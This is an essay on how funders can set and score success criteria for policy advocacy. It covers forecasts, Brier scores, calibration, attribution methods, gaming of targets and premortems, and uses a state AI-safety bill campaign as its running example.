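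Even with the law signed, it isn't obvious that a climate group should call the result a success. Both renewable energy developers and the oil and gas industry lobbied for the bill (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Many environmental advocates said it would dangerously weaken the National Environmental Policy Act. The House approved it 249 to 176 with 46 Democrats in favor, but Democratic leaders voted against it and complained that it did not guarantee the administration would follow through on low-carbon projects (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026).

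The group may well have wanted exactly this bill, but almost any bipartisan permitting law would have met its published target, including one that helped only pipelines. A better target would name a provision. Geman notes that renewables groups particularly wanted language making it harder to revoke a permit once an agency has issued it, so the group could have written "a permitting law that restricts the revocation of permits". The AI campaign names a provision when it insists that the law include fines.

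### Why ask for a probability at all

Lewars gives two reasons for attaching a probability to each target. Fundraisers like to offer donors impressive milestones, and those milestones become more realistic when the people who will do the work have to estimate the odds of each one. The probabilities also help donors spot targets that are too safe. If a grantee is 95 percent sure of everything it has promised, the donor should ask whether any of it matters. A high probability isn't always a bad sign, though. Lewars gives the example of a health charity that is 85 percent confident of reaching 10,000 people with oral rehydration solution, which would still be worthwhile.

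Asking for probabilities also makes it easier for grantees to admit that a project is a long shot. If one grantee promises to get a law passed, another gives it a 20 percent chance, and both fail, the donor has much less reason to feel misled by the second and may want to fund that grantee again. Lewars thinks missing an ambitious target is usually more informative than a perfect record.

Grantees state their probabilities while asking for money, so a group that admits to a 16 percent chance may lose the grant to one that claims 50. The foundation could guard against this by having its program officer write down a probability for each milestone before seeing the grantee's. If the officer puts the hearing at 15 percent and the director puts it at 40, they can discuss that specific difference, and one of them probably knows something about the chair that the other doesn't.

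### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the climate group's tax credit survives through 2029 but Congress cuts the loan subsidy. The group gave the tax credit a 60 percent chance of surviving, so that forecast scores (0.6 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.16. It gave the subsidy a 25 percent chance, so that forecast scores (0.25 − 0)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0625. The average of the two is about 0.11. The permitting forecast, at 65 percent, scores 0.1225. For comparison, a perfect forecaster would score 0, someone who was always certain and always wrong would score 1, and someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

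Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. Someone who thinks that an event has probability *q*, but states *p*, can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If the director thinks the hearing has a 60 percent chance, saying either 90 percent or 30 percent adds 0.09 to the expected score, so overclaiming and excessive caution are penalized equally. The director may still accept a score that is 0.09 worse to get a grant of $600,000 a year.

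A low Brier score doesn't prove that a forecaster is skilled, because it also depends on how easy the questions were. A grantee that sets only safe targets, gives each 95 percent and meets them all will score 0.0025. If one bill in ten passes, anybody can average about 0.09 by saying 10 percent for every bill. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217 on 743 forecasts, and Prieto could fairly compare this with 0.25 only because about half of the forecast events came true. A donor who ranked grantees by their Brier scores would mostly reward those with easy questions.

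### How many forecasts it takes

Calibration is a different test from the Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time. A single result can't show this, because when an event given a 25 percent chance happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in four that such events happen.

Sampling error determines how many forecasts a funder needs to check whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes eight independent forecasts at 60 percent, the share that come true will usually (19 times out of 20) fall within about 34 percentage points of 60, a range so wide that eight forecasts are a very weak test. The margin is about 15 points with 40 forecasts and 10 points with about 92. So a funder needs around 40 forecasts at roughly the same probability to catch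 a large error in calibration, and 90 or more to catch a moderate one. Checking ten probabilities, from near 0 to near 100 percent, would take at least 400 forecasts.

Very confident forecasts are an exception, because a few misses are enough to discredit them. A forecaster who is rightly 95 percent sure of each of eight events will be wrong about three or more of them less than 1 percent of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated overall, but the events they called at least 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight forecasts in that group, compared with at least 40 in every other group.

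Smaller biases are much harder to find. When Prieto put all of Open Philanthropy's scored forecasts into only two groups, above and below 50 percent, the evidence of general overconfidence was still weak. Of GiveWell's 660 forecasts, 198 had resolved. Events to which it had given an average probability of 17 percent happened 25 percent of the time. If the resolved forecasts were spread evenly over ten groups, each group had about 20, so a gap of eight points could easily be chance.

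A single project will never produce nearly this many forecasts. The campaign has five milestones, and the climate group's plan has twelve probabilities, several of which depend on the same elections. A donor learns less from correlated forecasts than from the same number of independent ones. Only a funder can pool enough forecasts, and at five milestones per grant it would need 80 grants to reach 400. For one campaign, the probabilities are useful mainly at the beginning, when the board and the foundation can argue about them.

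Funders that do pool forecasts should also be careful about who scores them. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, as Prieto acknowledges. By March 2022, staff had dealt with 858 predictions, marking 115 of them "not assessed", and another 487 were overdue. If awkward cases are more likely to fall into those two groups, the published scores overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Milestones taken from a legislature's public record largely avoid this problem, because an outsider could score them.

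### How long it takes

Lewars estimates that a project should need about half a day a year to complete a plan of this kind. Someone who had done this work inside an organization replied publicly that it usually takes longer for a single funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Lewars, who has also been on the charity side of such arrangements, answered that the work can take under half a day, at least if nobody has to gather special data. Lewars added that the climate group could report on its plan in under ten minutes by writing "passed" or "didn't pass" beside each item, and that grantees take longer because they want to explain the results.

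Neither of them offered a record of hours, and they seem to be timing different tasks. Writing "passed" beside a bill takes much less time than agreeing on what to count. Lewars concedes as much when advising large donors to pay a specialist partly because the work involves negotiating with grantees. The ten-minute figure also doesn't fit the whole climate plan, because somebody would have to work out whether the group had "defended" the Energy Department's other funding, and that could take much of the half day.

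Both sides think the remedy is for funders to share indicators. The person who disputed the half day suggested a common vocabulary among the major donors. Lewars thought funders could agree on indicators fairly easily, since they should all want to know about the same real progress. Lewars also thought a funder is better placed to ask this of another funder than a grantee who depends on both. Agreement will be harder for donors who want different things from the same group. For example, one may care about the fines in the bill and another about how many legislators can now explain what a safety framework is.

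The campaign has only one funder so far, so it can prepare for this easily. It should write its five milestones before it approaches a second foundation, and offer them unchanged. If that foundation wants its own indicator, the director can ask which decision would depend on it, and drop the request from the negotiation if no decision would.

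## Why political outcomes are hard to write criteria for

The campaign's five milestones all come from the legislature's public record, so anyone can check whether they happened. It is much harder to judge what they show about the campaign's success. A bill can take ten years to pass, or pass because of a scandal, and dozens of groups may have worked on it. People who agree about the dangers of AI may still disagree about whether the law helps. Wording the criteria carefully can solve some of these problems but not all.

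### What better wording can fix

Political change often takes longer than a grant. In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", a 2011 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt note that the US health care law of 2010 followed decades of work and a prominent failure in the early 1990s. A success criterion due in 1995 would have recorded only the failure. Policies can also be reversed. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so a group that had counted the order as its success would have kept that success for about fifteen months. Adding a second date to the criterion can reduce this problem. The campaign could, for example, require the fines to still be in the law on June 30, 2031. But no criterion shortens the wait, and in a quiet year the public record looks the same whether a campaign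 might still revive or has ended for good.

Many groups usually work on the same decision, which makes it hard to attribute the result to any of them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,698 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. Even without very short comments and mass mailings, there were 2,664, or about 67 per proposed rule or request. A group could make being cited by the agency its success criterion, but a citation is weak evidence of influence. In a study of 854 federal rules that the paper describes, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, apparently to make the rule easier to defend in court.

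Shared credit also leads to double counting. Three organizations sponsored SB 1047. If one foundation had funded all three, and each had named a signed law as its success criterion, signing the bill would have let the foundation report three successes from one law. A joint criterion would prevent this but would not show which group mattered most, although each group could register its own part in advance, such as getting the fines into the bill or winning over the committee chair.

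Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign, and better criteria can't change that. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks, though no law required it. If a state now requires them to publish such frameworks, some of the content would have appeared anyway, and nobody can say how much.

The consulting firm Redstone Strategy Group tries to estimate how much a campaign changes the chance of success. Its method, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, has funders score nine conditions from 1 to 5, such as whether the cause has powerful champions inside government. Funders score the conditions once as they stand and once as they expect them to be after the campaign. The method converts each set of scores into a probability of success, and the difference between the two probabilities is the campaign's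 contribution. For one state's renewable energy requirement, Redstone estimated a 90 percent chance of success with grants from the Hewlett Foundation and a contribution of 50 percentage points, which implies a 40 percent chance without them. If the state raises its requirement, that supports the 90 percent estimate, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants, so nobody learns whether the 40 percent estimate should have been 80. Recording the estimate without grants is still useful because a foundation can challenge an implausible one before awarding the money.

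Chance events can make a project look good or bad. Suppose that in the summer of 2022 a group had set a milestone of a Senate hearing on AI risk within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its chief executive testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The group would have met its milestone even if it had done nothing. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and one spin a day. Taken literally, that gives a three-year campaign about a 5 percent chance. Advocates control whether they have a bullet ready. Criteria can therefore reduce the role of luck by measuring readiness, for instance whether the campaign has a bill that outside lawyers have reviewed and a legislator willing to introduce it at short notice. These are outputs, but they are what the staff can answer for. A funder can also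 average out some of the luck across many grants.

Goals change as AI changes, and better criteria come closer to fixing this difficulty than the others. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A campaign that copied that figure into its success criterion could meet the criterion with a law that misses a dangerous model trained for $10 million. It would do better to state the threshold's purpose, such as covering the developers of the most capable models on an agreed independent ranking, and to adopt an amendment rule like the one the nonprofit's board uses. Representatives of the Walton Family Foundation, replying to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, say that the foundation lets grantees revise their measures through a formal process, and that the details usually change while the core plan stays the same. If the nonprofit decides it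 no longer wants the law at all, it has a new project and should record how the old one ended.

Success criteria can't settle disagreement over whether a law is good. Governor Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, while its sponsors thought it would make a catastrophe less likely. If he had signed the bill, the sponsors would have met their criterion whoever was right. Jack Lewars, whose firm sells monitoring plans, concedes that no plan will settle the question if reasonable people disagree about whether slowing AI down does any good. A group can at most write down why it expects the law to help, so that later readers can tell a campaign that failed to pass its law from one that passed a useless law.

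### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Teles and Schmitt conclude from difficulties like these that funders may do better to evaluate advocates instead of campaigns. They compare the health care law with the attempt to pass a national limit on carbon emissions. Both campaigns had money, business allies and years of preparation. Congress passed the health care law, but the carbon limit never reached the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

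Tactics that succeed once can also stop working when others copy them or opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everybody did it, and opponents of public interest lawsuits eventually built their own legal organizations. Because the result of one campaign is a poor guide to the next, funders should look at what carries over, which Teles and Schmitt think is mainly an organization's capacity to read politics, understand its opponents and change course. They want program officers to stay close enough to politics to judge this capacity themselves, and to find out which groups others in the field trust and listen to.

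Advocates' judgments of each other are biased. Groups that compete for money judge each other too harshly, friends are too generous, and all advocates have reason to exaggerate their importance. Program officers' own intuition may be unreliable too. *Assessing Advocacy* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition only when their environment is fairly regular and they have long practice in it. Chess players meet both conditions, but program officers who fund advocacy mostly don't. If results are too noisy to show whether a campaign was any good, they are probably also too noisy for a program officer to learn from them which advocates are good.

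The foundation can also write criteria for judging advocates. In January 2027, it could name six committee staffers and predict that at least four will mention the nonprofit without prompting when asked whom they consult on AI. Somebody outside the campaign would interview them by the end of 2028. This would test the nonprofit's reputation, but not whether the nonprofit deserves it.

Teles told Firetail, a consultancy that evaluates advocacy, "I'm not a complete measurement nihilist." Teles worries that measurement meant to help an organization improve turns into an audit once a donor starts looking at it. This is a good reason to keep the staff's candid notes from the foundation, but a weaker reason to show the foundation nothing when it pays $600,000 a year.

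Lewars's main reply to such pessimism is that monitoring progress is much easier than measuring impact, and the arguments about luck and credit don't refute this. To monitor a campaign, a donor only has to check whether it has met its milestones, whereas measuring impact also requires finding out whether the group caused the result and whether the result did any good. For example, a donor can check whether the technology committee has held a hearing on the bill by May 31, 2027, without having to work out what caused the hearing.

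Another of Teles and Schmitt's arguments does count against monitoring. They warn that an early win can provoke opponents to organize, and that a modest law can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem. Suppose the state passes a bill in 2027 that only commissions a study of AI risk. The staff might report this as progress while the committee chair considers the subject closed. Even if every fact in the report were accurate, it could mislead the board about how the campaign is going.

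Funders can also easily mistake monitoring data for evidence of impact. The Walton Family Foundation helped pay for a 2009 report that criticized how American schools evaluate teachers. The education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited it in a speech, and the foundation's representatives call this "clear and objective evidence" that the grantee was having an impact. The citation shows that Duncan or a speechwriter knew about the report, but Duncan may already have agreed with it. For a later report, the foundation measured press coverage and downloads, though Teles calls downloads a "vanity metric".

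### Looking for causes without a trial

Unlike a medical trial, a campaign for one bill has no comparison group, so evaluators look for evidence they would expect to find if the campaign had affected the outcome. They have four main methods, and a campaign can prepare for each before it knows the result.

In process tracing, evaluators write out each step by which the campaign might have produced the result, list the evidence that each step should have left, and check the same evidence against rival explanations. Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) describes several tests for weighing that evidence. In a hoop test, evaluators look for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. Not finding it seriously weakens the explanation, but finding it shows only that the explanation is still possible. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence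 that would be very hard to explain in any other way. Finding it makes the explanation almost certain, but not finding it does little to weaken the explanation.

The guide takes its examples from a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, which Oxfam evaluated by process tracing in January 2013. One claim, that the campaign had taught local groups to plan and lobby together, passed a hoop test because there had been little coordinated lobbying before the campaign published its main report. Another claim was that the campaign had made Ghana's health insurance authority change how it counted its active members. The authority had first dismissed the report, but a Ghanaian delegation later told a meeting in Geneva that the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". That statement is close to a smoking gun for the change in counting, but it doesn't show whether Ghana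 came any nearer to free health care, the campaign's goal.

The logic behind the tests is Bayes' rule, which can be written as

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

Suppose the AI campaign claims that the fines in the final law came from its draft, and an evaluator starts out 30 percent confident of this. The chances below are invented.

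| Test | Chance of this evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the bill's author received the draft before fines first appeared in the bill | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun: the law repeats an odd phrase from the draft | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

Befani and Stedman-Bryce used this kind of calculation on the Ghana campaign in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (2017). They argue that explicit criteria for evidence reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what one already believes. A later paper from the Centre for Development Impact recommends using the tests with written scoring guides and without the formal calculation. That seems sensible when the inputs are guesses, because a table like this one can make them look like measurements.

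The nonprofit could choose both tests in January 2027 and put them in its sealed record. The 2015 guide recommends choosing tests before collecting evidence, although it notes that evaluators can't always know what to look for. Process tracing normally starts from a known outcome, so the nonprofit would need a second set of tests in case the bill dies. For example, it could state in advance what evidence would show that the chair opposed the fines specifically, not the whole bill.

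According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, process tracing can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. Even if the claim that the fines came from the nonprofit's draft passes every test, the legislature might have written its own fines without it.

Contribution analysis starts from the theory of change. Evaluators check that the theory is plausible, that the group did what it had planned, and that the expected results followed, and they take other influences into account. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combine it with process tracing and describe the aim as "increasing our confidence" that a project had an impact, not measuring the impact. The most useful part to write in advance is the list of other influences, because after a victory everyone involved will have a reason to forget one. The campaign's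 list might include a serious accident involving AI, a governor who had already promised a law, and developers who wanted a mild state law to prevent a harsher one. For each, the nonprofit can name the news reports, speeches or lobbying records that would reveal it.

Interviews with policymakers can uncover things that never reach the public record. Lewars finds it surprisingly effective to telephone congressional staff and ask how influential a group was. But the answers depend on who is asked. *TAI Evaluation of Beneficial Ownership Policy Outcomes* (Sabarre, Bruno-van Vijfeijken and colleagues, 2021) covers eight policy successes in making companies reveal who really owns them, in places from Britain to Nigeria. The evaluators interviewed 36 grantees and outside informants, as well as eight funders, and surveyed 19 grantees. The grantees believed the successes would not have been possible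 without their own work and the funders' support.

One would expect grantees to say that to an evaluator their funders had hired. Sabarre and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they studied only successes, did not test alternative explanations and cannot claim that the grants caused the results. A campaign could avoid much of this trouble by deciding beforehand which offices an outsider will interview, including those of the bill's opponents, and by promising to hold the interviews whether it wins or loses. The interviewer should ask what changed the official's mind before mentioning the nonprofit.

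Text matching compares a group's draft with the law. Lewars reports that the best projects can point to language in an enacted bill and show how it came from their work. Software can help find the matching language. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) trained models on 4,721 pairs of legislative passages that people had sorted into five classes, then used the models to compare whole sections and bills. To set the test in advance, the group would seal its draft before the bill appears and choose how similar the two texts must be to count as a match. It should also list earlier bills on the subject, such as SB 1047, because the bill's author may have borrowed the same words from one of them.

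A similarity score doesn't show what a clause does, so a lawyer still has to read the text. One common measure counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Changing "shall" to "may" takes four edits, so a 200-character clause would score as 98 percent the same even though a duty to publish safety frameworks had become optional.

### A nutrition campaign in Tanzania

A published evaluation from Tanzania shows how much these methods can achieve. Before the 2015 election, a coalition called the Partnership for Nutrition in Tanzania tried to get nutrition into the parties' manifestos, which strongly guide government policy there. It produced a booklet of recommendations. Sympathetic members of parliament launched the booklet in February 2015 and passed it to colleagues, including some who were drafting the ruling party's manifesto.

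The evaluators combined contribution analysis with process tracing. They searched the 2010 and 2015 manifestos for 114 terms and interviewed four members of parliament, 12 senior officials and 11 other people. They also tested the rival explanations that nutrition had already been prominent in the manifestos and that other groups' lobbying had put it there.

Mentions of nutrition rose from one to 15 in the ruling party's manifesto and fell from five to one or two (the evaluation gives both figures) in the main opposition's. Neither manifesto contained any of the booklet's sentences word for word. A civil servant on the ruling party's drafting committee confirmed receiving the recommendations, and the evaluators found no other group that had lobbied the parties on nutrition. They concluded that the campaign had contributed to the ruling party's manifesto, but made no such claim about the opposition's.

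The conclusion is plausible but less secure than the evaluators suggest. They had worked with the coalition from the start, and parliament refused them access to its records. More importantly, the sitting president, a member of the ruling party, had declared himself a "nutrition champion" and issued a national call to action on nutrition in 2013. The evaluators mention this but concentrate on whether rival groups had lobbied the parties. The president's interest may have encouraged both the campaign and the drafters. That would make it a confounder, a shared cause that can make two things rise together even if neither affects the other. The opposition's manifesto doesn't help to separate the explanations, because the opposition got less attention from the campaign and also had no reason to follow the president.

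The coalition could have made its result easier to interpret by writing down, before the drafting began, which recommendations it hoped to see adopted. Fifteen mentions in 180 pages show that the drafters thought of nutrition, but a party can mention a problem many times without promising to act on it.

### Would groups game a written target?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up. An AI safety grantmaker cited the law to Jason Green-Lowe to explain why funders might not want explicit targets. If a funder scored advocacy groups on how many congressional meetings they held, groups could schedule hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025 after several funders had turned it down. He had earlier spent five years helping to score grant applications for homelessness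 services, and he rejects this objection to explicit targets.

Green-Lowe first points out, correctly, that some gaming does not make every formal criterion useless. That is enough to refute the broadest form of the objection. Applicants who are good at socializing with funders can also game a funder that has no written criteria.

A funder can sometimes repair a bad measure by adding others. If groups might hold worthless meetings, for example, the funder can score the quality of the meetings as well as count them. This works if someone independent can judge quality, perhaps by asking the congressional staffers whether they learned anything, but not if the group grades its own meetings. Each added measure also takes time that a staff of four doesn't have.

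Green-Lowe then offers two comparisons. Restaurants know that inspectors will check for clean floors and expired food, and the easiest way to pass is to clean the floor and throw out the food. A homeless shelter scored on how many people sleep in decent beds can raise its score only by giving people decent beds. Both examples are convincing because the measure is very close to the goal. Giving people beds is most of what a shelter is for, while a meeting with a congressional aide is only a means to something else. The comparison therefore supports scoring groups on enacted provisions much more than on meetings. Green-Lowe's suggested measures include both, along with press mentions and endorsements.

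Green-Lowe also assumes that a five-page scoring guide for a million-dollar grant is usually not worth gaming, though he accepts that people would find clever ways around a one-page checklist for a billion-dollar grant. He cites no evidence for this assumption, and it seems doubtful for a small group like the AI campaign, whose grant pays for its entire staff and which could hold an extra meeting in half an hour.

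The last safeguard is that grantmakers may overrule the score if they explain why. This makes gaming less attractive, but it also removes some of the predictability that applicants wanted from written criteria, so a funder should overrule rarely and record each time it does. Green-Lowe concludes that vagueness currently does far more harm than gaming would. That may be true, but nobody seems to have measured either harm.

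Even criteria based on outcomes can be gamed. The campaign's kill criterion counts approvals by any two committees, so a director who feared closure could ask for the bill to go to a friendly committee with little power over it. The board can prevent this by requiring, before the 2027 session, that one of the two be the technology committee. Results that are harder to get without real progress are generally safer targets, so a vote by a reluctant committee is a better target than a count of meetings.

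### The memo that nobody followed

A measure can also fail when nobody is gaming it. Placement programs often want to count how many people they have put into government and how long those people stay. Lewars replied to one such suggestion that 24 months in a job is not enough, and that a program should show that the people it places can influence decisions.

Lewars recalled an organization that had reported a success of this sort. Somebody it had placed had written a memo about a decision on AI safety, and the National Security Council, which advises the US president, had received it. But about a week before the organization reported this, the administration had ignored the memo and done the exact opposite. Lewars doesn't name the organization or the decision, so nobody else can check the story. In the story, the program found a candidate, an agency hired them, they worked on the right subject,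 and their advice reached the people who would decide. A program that had chosen any of these steps as its success criterion would have met it without achieving what mattered, which was getting the administration to follow the advice.

A placement may still be worthwhile if the government ignores one memo, since governments ignore most advice and the same person might write ten more memos. A better approach would be for the program to track all the major recommendations that placed staff make over two years and count how many the government adopts. The program would also need to write down, before each decision, how likely the government was to do the same thing anyway. Otherwise the safest way to score well would be to recommend whatever the administration already planned to do. Much of this advice is confidential, so the program may have to rely on a former supervisor's account, given to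 an evaluator who agrees not to publish the details.

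## Premortems and the warning signs they produce

A tripwire can only guard against a problem that somebody anticipated, and people who have just agreed on a plan seldom look for its problems. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organization MITRE, describes how the psychologist Gary Klein demonstrated this at a 2022 workshop. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed the odd order of events but had explained it away.

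Klein's remedy is the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why.

### How to run one

Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) describes the basic procedure. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout drawn from an earlier book by Klein, adds timings and a follow-up. Together they give six steps, and the meeting takes about an hour.

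1. Everyone learns the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely. In the handout, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows a disaster but not its cause.
3. Each person spends three minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and a facilitator writes it on a whiteboard. They keep going around the room until the lists run out.
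5. The team deals with the two or three most serious problems and sets another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to see whether any of the problems has begun to appear.

People writing an ordinary risk list ask what might go wrong. Klein thinks they quietly assume the plan will work, which limits what they come up with. They may also sense that the leader doesn't want to hear about fatal flaws. In a premortem, the leader has already told the team to assume the plan has failed, so someone who names a fatal flaw is doing what the leader asked. In one of Klein's examples, a project to supply software to military planners, a team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant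 to mention.

In a worst-case exercise, a team imagines the worst thing that could happen, which is often not the most likely way to fail. For the AI campaign, the worst case might be a bribery scandal, while the most likely failure is a committee chair who never schedules a hearing. Researchers have compared this exercise with the premortem. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, both exercises produced about the same number of reasons the plan could fail and about the same number of solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The two exercises produced different kinds of reasons in both comparisons, so a team with a spare hour might do both.

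### What the experiments measured

Articles recommending premortems often rely on a single figure, 30 percent. Klein wrote that people become 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened, and cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the paper measured how many reasons people gave. Those who treated an event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than those who treated it as merely possible. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Someone who would otherwise list ten causes of failure would list thirteen, but the extra three may be trivial.

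The same paper separated two things that a premortem combines: looking back from the future and being certain of the outcome. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference to how people explained it. Certainty mattered much more. When the event was certain, people gave longer explanations and mentioned specific incidents more often. The leader can therefore probably skip the crystal ball, but should say that the plan has failed, not that it might fail.

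Later experiments have mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. By Collins's account, the premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Klein was testing his own method. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident, and the ratings don't establish whether these students were. The later rise in confidence is another reason for caution, since staff who write a solution beside every problem may feel better about a plan that is no safer.

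*Premortem*, a poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), reports a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a much simpler plan, in which everyone at a university had five days to change their password after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's change in confidence differed from that of the students who did the unrelated task. The poster concludes that the method led to "better idea generation", but it reports results only for confidence in the plan and understanding of it. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between people working alone and people working in groups. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, but the result suggests that a scattered board could do much of the exercise by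 email.

The largest tests of premortems are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three pre-registered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, run with Maurice Schweitzer and Annie Duke, the source of the "state and a date" rule. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather, and did not make them more likely to act to improve their results. Some of that blame is fair, because nobody who predicts a basketball game can influence it. Campaign staff should still watch for this habit, because it is much easier to write "the legislature wasn't ready" than "we never asked the chair's staff what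 they wanted".

There is less evidence on whether premortems lead to better plans, but it is fairly good. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced program managers and engineers. The researchers assigned them at random to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which method a team had used judged that the premortem teams' risks were more often both creative and plausible, and that their changes to the plan were more effective. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting problems that project had missed. The experiment had only about 20 teams, so it needs repeating.

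*Premortem light* (2016) went further by having participants carry out their plans. Forty-eight officer cadets worked in small teams on six field challenges, using a short premortem for half of the challenges and their usual plan check for the rest. With the premortem they made better plans and fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. But the cadets learned within minutes whether a plan had worked, which may take three years in a campaign.

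The evidence from longer projects is more mixed. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Energy Department sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. It concluded that premortems are a far more efficient way to identify risks, but the review was written by practitioners who already favored the method. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams from the start of a year-long video game project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, but it shows that a team can identify a fatal problem, write down a remedy and still carry on with the original plan.

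None of these studies tested whether a premortem gets people to stop a bad project in time. They also didn't test Klein's claim that the exercise makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble, which is the claim that matters most for tripwires.

### Few premortems in AI governance

No AI governance group or funder appears to have published a premortem of one of its own projects. Some may well do them in private, since opponents could use a list of the ways a campaign could fail. Research projects have less reason for secrecy, and *Can imagining the worst help us succeed?* shares the notes from a premortem at Living with Machines, a British project that applied data science to historical records. The team worried about silos, gatekeeping and research that would not justify its cost.

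The nearest equivalents concern whole movements. *Movement Collapse Scenarios* (2019) asks readers to imagine that by 2024 effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk, has disappeared or stopped doing anything useful, and describes four ways this could have happened. In a forum discussion titled *What would a pre-mortem for the long-termist project look like?*, one participant estimates about a 5 percent chance that the community grows too fast or an internal faction takes over, and its long-term causes suffer. The participant also wonders how detailed the exercise can get before it becomes "unhelpfully complex". A movement also has no board to meet when a warning sign appears, so nobody would be responsible for acting on even a good list of causes.

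*Have we already lost?* (2026) is a postmortem of the AI safety community's plan as the author understood it in 2024. It reports that many of the governance and policy parts have failed. Because the plan is one person's reconstruction, other people can dispute what it was. A premortem from 2024 would have left a dated list of expected failures to compare with the real ones.

### A premortem on the campaign

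Suppose the nonprofit holds its premortem in December 2026, before the board settles its criteria. The four staff, the five board members and a former aide to the technology committee attend. The board chair should announce that the campaign has been a disaster rather than that the bill has died, because the second wording excludes the case where the bill passes and the law does harm.

The group will probably list far more than five causes, but the board should turn only the five that worry it most into tripwires, because more tripwires mean more false alarms. If the board set 18 tripwires, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>).

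| What went wrong | The board meets within two weeks if |
|---|---|
| The technology committee's chair was never going to hold a hearing | By April 15, 2027, the committee has not scheduled one |
| Only one party backed the bill, and that party lost its majority in the 2028 election | By January 31, 2028, no legislator from the other party has co-sponsored the bill |
| Congress overrode state AI laws | At any time before June 30, 2029, either chamber of Congress passes a bill that would do so |
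| The campaign's coalition turned into a general protest against AI, and legislators backed away | In any one session, two of the coalition's public letters demand something that is not in the bill |
| The bill passed but made people less careful | At any time before June 30, 2029, the bill's author accepts an amendment that shields developers from lawsuits if they publish a framework (this covers only part of the danger) |

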